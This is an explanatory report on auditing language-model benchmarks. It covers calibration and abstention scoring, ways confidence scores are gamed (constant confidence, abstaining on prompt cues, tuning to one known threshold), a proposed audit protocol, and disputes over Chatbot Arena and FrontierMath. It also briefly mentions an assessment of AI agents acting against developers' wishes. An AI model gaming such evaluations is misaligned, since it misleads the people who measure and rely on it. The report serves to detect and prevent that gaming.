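The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. That person could check answers by looking them up, so this is hardly a fair comparison with models working from memory. Some models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the benchmark scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which mixes a content policy with uncertainty. A stated probability may also reflect how a model follows instructions more than how it decides what to say. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge this, and the benchmark can't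 settle it because it never lets a model abstain when it is unsure.

### Publishing more than one threshold

Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards score correct answers, errors and abstentions separately and publish the results over a range of thresholds, so that readers can use the ranking that fits how much errors matter to them. He rescored SimpleQA results from 2024 to show the effect.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
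|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models Ravikumar rescored, GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth at L = 1. At L = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the models, although it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, so the new scores measure their default behavior and can't show how they would answer if they were told the scoring rule.

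Always abstaining scores higher than every model at both penalties. Ravikumar accepts this as the right result for a user who faces those penalties, but it makes a single threshold a poor measure of ability. Scoring the models at a range of thresholds shows where each one stops being worth consulting. For o1-preview, which was right on 47% of the questions it attempted, that happens at t = 0.47.

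He also wants leaderboards to report how often each model abstains, to publish a calibration measure beside accuracy, and to include questions for which abstaining is the only correct response, such as asking a model with no clock for the current time in a named town. Readers need the abstention rate to interpret the calibration measure, because a model that answers only the easiest quarter of a test can look better calibrated than one that attempts every question, even if it is no better at predicting its own errors.

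Average abstention rates can hide differences between groups of users. If a model declines more medical questions in Swahili than in English, it may be less able to answer them in Swahili, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. Ravikumar suggests comparing the model's accuracy in each language on attempted questions of equal difficulty. If the Swahili answers are much more accurate than the English ones, the model is probably abstaining too readily in Swahili.

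## Can confidence scores be gamed, and do held-out thresholds prevent it?

Developers can game confidence scores, sometimes without meaning to. A model can state the same confidence for every answer, abstain whenever a prompt contains certain cues, or learn the right behaviour for only one confidence threshold. Held-out thresholds, which appear in the test but not in training or tuning, expose a model that has learned only one threshold. They do little to expose a model that relies on cues, and they stop being held out once a developer trains on the whole range from 0 to 1. Organisers get stronger protection if they draw the threshold at random after the model has stated its confidence, because the model then earns the best expected score by stating its confidence honestly. But that design tests only the confidence a model states, and the model may not abstain in line with it.

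### One number for every answer

On a test of realistic size, a model that outputs its average accuracy as its confidence on every question can look better calibrated than one that outputs its true chance of being right on each question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 100. If it outputs those probabilities, the share of correct answers in each group will still differ from the predicted share by luck, and the measured calibration error will average about 3.2 points. If it outputs 70% on all 200 questions, the auditor measures one larger group, luck has less effect, and the error averages about 2.3 points.

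A calibration measure is truthful if it rewards honesty, as a proper scoring rule does. The example shows that expected calibration error isn't truthful, while the Brier score gives the honest model a better score (0.17) than the constant one (0.21).

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed calibration error that doesn't depend on how the auditor groups the answers. A constant confidence of 70% would also do well on this measure, so it helps that the paper also reports the AUC, the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for any constant confidence.

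High accuracy can make uninformative confidence scores look well calibrated. Wu and colleagues asked models to rate each step of their solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for a small model they had trained. But 89% of Gemini's steps were correct, so high confidence on every step was close to its actual accuracy. The small model got 54% of its steps right, yet it was better at telling its right steps from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with Gemini's 0.72.

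A model can also end up with constant confidence by accident. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to state better confidence estimates, in three separate runs. Two of the three trained models stated 29% confidence on about 99% of their answers. Their Brier scores were still far better than the original model's, because the original had stated at least 90% confidence on nearly everything and was often wrong. But their AUC was close to chance, about 0.3 below that of the estimates Moon had trained them to copy.

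### Cues instead of knowledge

If a model gets most questions about obscure awards wrong, it can improve its score by abstaining whenever a question contains the word "award", without estimating its own chance of being right. Changing the threshold won't reveal this, because the questions contain the word at every threshold.

Moon looked for such shortcuts in a version of OLMo 3 trained to abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. A simple program given only each question's dataset, type and subject popularity was worse than the model at choosing which questions to answer, so the model had learned more than those cues. But training the model on labels made for a different model worked just as well as training it on its own. It had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general, rather than which ones it would get wrong itself. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's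 own labels worked slightly better.

Instructions unrelated to confidence or scoring can also act as cues. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions that the trained OLMo 3 answered at a 75% threshold rose from 1% to about 94%. The original model had the same weakness, and its share rose from 38% to 97%.

Larger models seem to rely more on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. The researchers summarised each question's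 wording and topic in only ten numbers, which could miss a rare cue.

Their experiment on Gemma 3 27B is more direct. They altered the model's internal activity along a direction that separated its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Most of this change came from a shift in the model's confidence, and about a quarter came from a change in how much confidence it required before answering.

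### Tuning to a known threshold

A model can behave perfectly at one threshold and badly at others. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. It has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the remaining 20. If the developer knows that t = 0.5, it can train the model to answer the 80 easier questions and abstain on the rest. The model then scores 75.5 points on average, the best possible result.

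If the organiser changes t to 0.9 and the model keeps answering the same 80 questions, it averages 83.5 points. Always abstaining would earn 90, and answering only the 50 easiest questions would earn 92.5 on average. The original score did not show this, because at t = 0.5 a model only needs to tell whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reports this with TruthRL, which trains models with one fixed penalty for errors. The trained model's abstention rate hardly changed when the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Such a model may still suit a user whose needs match the trained penalty. Its score misleads only if readers take it as evidence about other thresholds.

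### Drawing the threshold after the model commits

An organiser can prevent tuning to a threshold by choosing it last:

1. The model gives an answer and states its confidence, q.
2. The organiser draws a threshold t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
3. If q is above t, the organiser marks the answer, which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise the organiser treats the reply as an abstention, which earns t.

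Let p be the model's true confidence, the probability that it actually assigns to being right. The organiser marks the answer with probability q, and a marked answer earns p on average, which contributes pq. Thresholds between q and 1 earn their own value, which contributes (1 − q²)/2. The expected score is therefore

pq + (1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 + pq − q²/2

The slope of this expression in q is p − q, so the expected score rises until q reaches p and falls after that. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives 0.5 + 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.68, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.5 + 0.54 − 0.405 = 0.635. The exaggeration lowers the expected score only when t falls between 0.6 and 0.9, because the organiser then marks an answer worth 0.6 on average when abstaining would have scored more. Misstating confidence in either direction lowers the expected score by (q − p)²/2.

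The organiser can publish the whole procedure, because a developer who knows it still has no particular threshold to tune to.

With the result y (1 or 0) in place of p, this becomes the familiar (1 + y)/2 minus half the Brier score:

1/2 + yq − q²/2 = (1 + y)/2 − (q − y)²/2

Wu et al. and He et al. both derive this relationship, up to a change of scale. An organiser can therefore calculate the average directly instead of making a random draw, which also removes the effect of chance.

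The term (1 + y)/2 removes an incentive in the Brier score to answer wrong on purpose. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.24 if it gives its best answer and states 60% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets a perfect 0. Under the random threshold, where higher is better, the deliberate wrong answer scores 0.5, compared with an expected 0.68 for the honest attempt.

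The threshold t has to be drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. If it always fell between 0.5 and 0.9, a model that was 90% confident could state 100%, or one that was 50% confident could state 10%, without affecting its score. Wu and colleagues show that honesty is the only best strategy if t has some chance of falling in every part of the range, even if the chances aren't equal. They also tried a distribution that favours thresholds near 0 and 1, which penalises confident errors more heavily.

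A random threshold can't show whether a model acts on the confidence it states. Moon asked OLMo 3 for its confidence in each answer and, separately, gave it the same questions with a 75% confidence threshold in the prompt. The model's decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 34% of questions. On 65%, it abstained even though it had stated confidence above 75%.

### Following a threshold in the prompt

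A different design puts an unseen threshold, t, in the prompt before the model responds, and doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. The auditor checks whether the model's decisions to answer or decline change with t as they should. This is closer to what a user needs from a model that sometimes declines to answer.

Moon ran this test on 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from three successive training stages of four open models. The models were OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The short factual questions came from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each prompt used an open rubric that gave t points for abstaining.

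At t = 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. This rise does not show that the models had started to follow the rule, which requires more abstention at higher t. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

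Abstention was already at 93% with the line at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because abstention also didn't rise without the line. Moon tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the line in place, several of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and increasing t to 0.9 raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

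Other changes of wording had much larger effects than the threshold:

| Prompt at t = 0.75 | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Original rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

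Moon also checked each question separately. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 because it is less than 50% confident should decline it at t = 0.9 too. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may change how confident the model is.

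With the line, reversals almost disappeared, but mainly because the models declined to answer nearly every question. This could be honest behaviour if they estimated that almost every answer was more likely wrong than right. At t = 0.5, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to guess on those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. Still, the models could have answered many more questions by making better use of their own signals, since a filter based on those signals answered 46% on average, with 71% accuracy.

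### Giving the model its probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate in the prompt. For each of 50 questions, the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

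Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell as the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in cases where the decision should change, then subtracted the fall in cases where it should not. A model that follows the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignores the threshold would score 0. The average score was 0.037.

The measure is demanding, since a model whose decisions shift gradually around the right thresholds could score only 0.22. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the models' own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so their results reflect two problems. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and two versions of Tulu 3 reached about 0.5. Some models can evidently compare two numbers but fail to do so when the prompt also includes a question and answer.

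Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the real question and answer. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. So a model's success with a supplied probability doesn't show that it will follow a threshold in ordinary use.

Kumaran and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of ten on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and concluded that the models do use their confidence to follow instructed thresholds. But the fit is loose, as Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a 10% threshold. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

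Prompt wording mattered in this experiment too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely worked for Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a 100% threshold, and used the one that produced 100% abstention. Choosing the best prompt is reasonable for studying what Gemma can do, but an auditor who did this would overstate how well the model follows thresholds in general.

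### Can training teach it?

Several groups have trained models to respond to confidence thresholds. Their results are hard to compare because they held out different things.

| Training | Thresholds in training | Unseen thresholds in the test | New data in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, stated confidence | All from 0 to 1 | None | Other mathematics sets, SimpleQA |
| He and colleagues, threshold in prompt | 0 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95, on one competition only | Most of eight benchmarks |
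| Moon, two thresholds | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 | PopQA, SimpleQA Verified |
| Moon, four thresholds | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8 | PopQA |

Wu and colleagues first put random thresholds in the prompt of a 4-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, but the model's refusals didn't depend on the threshold. They then trained it to state a confidence with each answer, using the reward averaged over all thresholds. Its AUC on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, rose from 0.72 to 0.90.

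The training covered only mathematics, so SimpleQA's factual questions test whether its benefits transfer. The AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues describe the calibration error as on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.46, it is close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31. The model was right on only 5.8% of the questions, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it would have answered at least 40% of them wrongly. It had learned something general about ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its confidence was still far too high.

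He et al. found a likely reason why the attempt with thresholds in the prompt failed. The training method samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. But if half the responses are wrong answers and half are abstentions, the division removes this difference, so a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as +1 at both thresholds.

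Their method leaves out the division. It also starts with the full penalties and gradually shrinks all rewards at high thresholds, so that a few very large penalties don't dominate the training. Trained this way, a 4-billion-parameter model raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49% as the threshold t rose from 0.1 to 0.9. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again ignored the threshold.

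The model follows thresholds much better on some subjects than on others. A larger, 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 points on SimpleQA Verified and 21 points on AA-Omniscience, and always abstaining would have scored higher on both. He and colleagues also tested thresholds 0.01 apart, but training had used thresholds with two decimal places, so the model had almost certainly seen every value up to 0.90, and only the range from 0.90 to 0.95 was new. The performance trend continued smoothly in that range, but the test covered only two years of AIME problems, and the training had included mathematics. The prompt used the same wording throughout.

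Training a model on the whole range of thresholds is legitimate, because a model that then follows any threshold on new questions has learned what the test is meant to measure. But such training means that secret thresholds do little to prevent gaming, so the test has to rely mostly on new questions and new wording.

Moon's experiments support this. The version of OLMo 3 trained at two thresholds answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the unseen 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 54% at the unseen 0.4, 27% at 0.5 and 19% at the unseen 0.6. It scored better than always abstaining would have at 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. It failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule behind its training labels closely enough, though a model can follow a threshold without doing so. This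 was a single run with 50% more training, so the extra thresholds may not be the only cause of the improvement.

This model passes a test with held-out thresholds if the test measures only coverage. But when Moon added the request for a short reply, the model answered 93% of questions at t = 0.75 instead of 6%. An auditor who varied only the threshold would have missed this change.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, held out both thresholds and data. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85 on new TriviaQA questions and on another factual set, NQ-Open. In one version, the reward depended on the threshold in the prompt. In another, it always used 0.75. The threshold-dependent version scored 0.036 higher on TriviaQA, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and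 in one of the three training runs it scored lower. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 points in both versions, so there is no sign that the threshold-dependent reward made the model more responsive to the threshold.

Terven and colleagues gave a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention. When He and colleagues used the same rewards throughout training, their model failed to distinguish thresholds. The rewards may be the cause. If every sampled response is an answer, changing t shifts all of the rewards equally, and subtracting the average reward cancels the shift.

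### Moving the threshold outside the model

A developer can also let a separate program decide whether to show an answer. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then, in a fresh conversation, judges whether its answer is correct. The program uses questions with known answers to convert the probability the model gives to "true" into an estimated chance that the answer is right. It shows the answer only if that estimate exceeds t.

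Under this design, coverage can't rise as the threshold t increases, because the confidence estimates stay fixed. The table compares this design with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The gain is the score per question minus the score per question from always abstaining.

| t | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, external threshold |
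|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The external threshold's advantage is clear at t = 0.5, uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. These results also overstate how well it works, because Moon calibrated it on answers from the same set of questions, though never on the question being judged. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the model answered 29% of questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, which did less harm. The method also needs a fair number of labelled questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labelled questions, but better when calibrated on 200.

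Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, which worked better than a filter based on the original model's judgement. On TriviaQA, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among the answers shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, the trained judge also beat the filter but scored lower than always abstaining would have.

If a program filters a model's answers by comparing a confidence estimate with a threshold, no threshold is really unseen, because the program can apply any number to the same estimate. Held-out data are a harder test. Auditors also need to know whether a score reflects the model alone or the model with its filter, because users may get only the model.

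### A test protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of these findings, not an established standard.

1. **Use private questions from several sources.** At least one source should differ from anything the developer used for training or calibration. Moon's transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA shows how much a change of source can matter, even between two sets of short factual questions.

2. **Ask for an answer and a confidence before mentioning any threshold.** Score them with the average over all thresholds. Report the AUC, and compare the result with that of a model that always states its own accuracy. This exposes constant confidence.

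3. **Run the same questions with several thresholds in the prompt.** Draw the values at random and ask the developer which ones it used in training. Some should lie between the trained values and some outside them. If the developer trained on the full range, the report should say that no threshold was held out.

4. **Vary the wording at each threshold.** One version could state the rule as point penalties, one could name the abstention reply, and one could add a harmless request such as keeping the reply short. Publish the results for every version, not just the best. This is adversarial prompting applied to abstention, and it catches models that respond to cues in the instructions.

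5. **Check consistency question by question.** Coverage shouldn't rise with t, and a model shouldn't answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Repeat some runs without changing anything to measure noise. When Moon sampled OLMo 3's replies five times with the same prompt, it made the same decision all five times on only 45% of questions. A model that always abstains passes this check, so it means little without the scores.

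6. **Compare models at equal coverage.** If one model answers 40% of questions and another 20%, keep only the half of the first model's answers with the highest stated confidence, then compare error rates. He and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained to state its confidence, but the two made errors at similar rates when they answered the same share of questions. Most of the difference was in how much they answered.

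7. **Define an abstention and test the grader.** Some replies never say "I don't know" but still give no answer. On one model, Moon's AI grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that searched the first sentence for set phrases counted 1%. People should check a sample, and the report should include the score for always abstaining.

With 500 questions, four thresholds and three wordings, the prompts that state a threshold require 6,000 runs per model. If a tenth of the decisions change between two thresholds, the margin of error on the change in abstention rate is about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a model that ignores the threshold when following it would change the rate by 20 points, but too large to rank two models that both respond well.

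## Who could run the audits, and who could enforce them?

Developers hold the training data that a thorough contamination audit needs, but they also profit from high scores. Outsiders have less reason to inflate a model's score, but they usually see only its answers. The most promising arrangement so far puts outside evaluators inside the company with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up versions of this in autumn 2026, though to assess safety rather than benchmark scores. Enforcement is weaker because the new AI laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk. A developer that inflates its score on a maths or programming test mostly risks losing customers or its place on a leaderboard.

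### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights and internal test logs | None where its own models are concerned | Very high | Decides what the public learns about its models |
| Benchmark owner | The hidden questions, but usually only a model's answers | Varies; some take money from developers they rank | High, at least on its own test | Can publish scores and remove entries |
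| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Usually no financial stake, but sometimes close social ties | High, but with few staff | Can publish within the terms of its agreement |
| Commercial auditor | Whatever the client agrees to | The client usually pays | Long experience of auditing, little of benchmarks | Normally reports to the client |
| Government institute | Mostly what developers volunteer | Has no product to sell, but answers to politicians | High at CAISI and AISI | Can publish, but can rarely compel |

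Developers can audit other companies' models as well as their own. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also tested a Claude model and a Gemini model, and it found real faults in the benchmark. But a company has a conflict of interest when it chooses which benchmarks to discredit.

Benchmark owners and independent evaluators could run an audit together. The owner has the hidden questions, and an evaluator embedded at the developer may be able to search the training data, but the owner won't want the questions on the developer's computers. The owner could instead supply a hash of every 13-word sequence in the test. The evaluator would hash the training text the same way, count the matches and publish the count. The developer would learn only about passages it already had. This method would miss paraphrases and translations, like any search for exact matches, and nobody seems to have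 tried it on a commercial model.

### Chatbot Arena: a leaderboard with customers

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. The organiser decides which models appear, how often, and which results become public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) therefore classes Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator, along with Scale AI.

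*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. A few large companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which score to publish. Meta had 27 versions in testing in a single month before it released Llama 4. The paper also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models included only 47.

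Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, as it does on a fixed test. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard (formerly LMArena), replied that the effect is much smaller. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of votes against its rival, so the gain matters only between models that are nearly tied. Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. But if the 3,000 old votes stay in the score, an 11-point bias would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes.

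New votes can't correct for a model tuned to please Arena's voters, because the same kind of voter casts them. Meta entered such a model, a version of Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

The two sides disagree less about access to data than they seem to, because most of the difference between their figures comes from what they count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights, or 38.6% together.

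Data from the Arena leaderboard can help a developer train for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a gain on the leaderboard itself, but it is still good evidence that the data is useful for tuning.

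Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few comparisons. They disclose this. Arena sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks, and Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes even the appearance of bias as a danger to Arena's business. In its reply, Arena doesn't dispute the figure of 27 versions. It says every developer may submit as many as it has capacity for, and that Cohere had nine models in private testing in early 2025. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere began private testing only for the study.

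The paper made five recommendations:

1. Publish every score, with no option to withdraw it.
2. Limit each developer to a small, publicly stated number of private versions, such as three at a time.
3. Retire the same proportion of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models.
4. Choose which models to compare according to where the rankings are most uncertain.
5. List every model that leaves the leaderboard.

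Arena has adopted the last of these. Its April 2026 rules provide for a public list of retired models, and it has kept a log of changes to its methods since July 2025. A developer that tests a model just before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the score if it isn't. Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. LMArena previously applied that label only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

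The main opportunity for selection remains because developers may still test multiple private versions, see the results and withdraw a version before it has a stable score. The rules set no limit on the number of versions. If Arena published that number alongside each score, readers could estimate how much selection had inflated the score, even if the private scores stayed secret.

### FrontierMath: a benchmark owned by a developer

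The FrontierMath dispute was about who had seen the questions. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and it got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

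In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been more open, and it set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results.

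None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

The economist Paul Romer objected that the holdout was too weak. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a convincing test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right that the holdout was weak, since a company that has a test problem can pay a mathematician to solve it.

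Epoch later did better with Tier 4, its hardest set. There it withheld both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private items. It also started to state OpenAI's access when reporting results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on both parts of each set:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
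| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither gap is statistically significant. The margin of error on the first is about 15 points, so the figures can't rule out a sizeable advantage from access. On Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. A gap at least that unusual would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over several runs, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of them were held out. That is some reassurance, though it is based on very few problems.

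OpenAI's ownership of the benchmark matters even if it never trained on the problems. Under the 2025 terms, Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. An outside auditor looking for errors like those Epoch found in 2026 would therefore have needed the consent of a company whose models the benchmark ranks. OpenAI also still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after the 2026 corrections, which gives it an opportunity its competitors lack to study the style of the problems.

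### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside audits. It defines such an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The plan doesn't cover benchmark scores in general, but it would cover a score that the developer relied on to argue that a model is safe.

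Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors use more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. On this scale, an outsider who tests a closed model with new questions can provide only low assurance about its training data, however good the questions are.

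Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also includes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of US listed companies. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

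Two of its principles apply directly to benchmark audits. One is that auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. For a secret test, this would require a contract that bars the developer from viewing, keeping or training on the material without consent, and a canary string unique to that developer. The other is that a company should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A developer accused of contamination could then show, for example, that the matching text came from an encyclopedia that the benchmark's writers had also used. Because contamination detectors are so often wrong, a workable dispute procedure would need a deadline and someone other than the auditor to decide.

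### Evaluators inside the companies

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any benchmark audit that relies on confidential data could include a similar statement.

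Anthropic went further in October, when it announced employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

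Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Without this right, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a problem.

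In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. The protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

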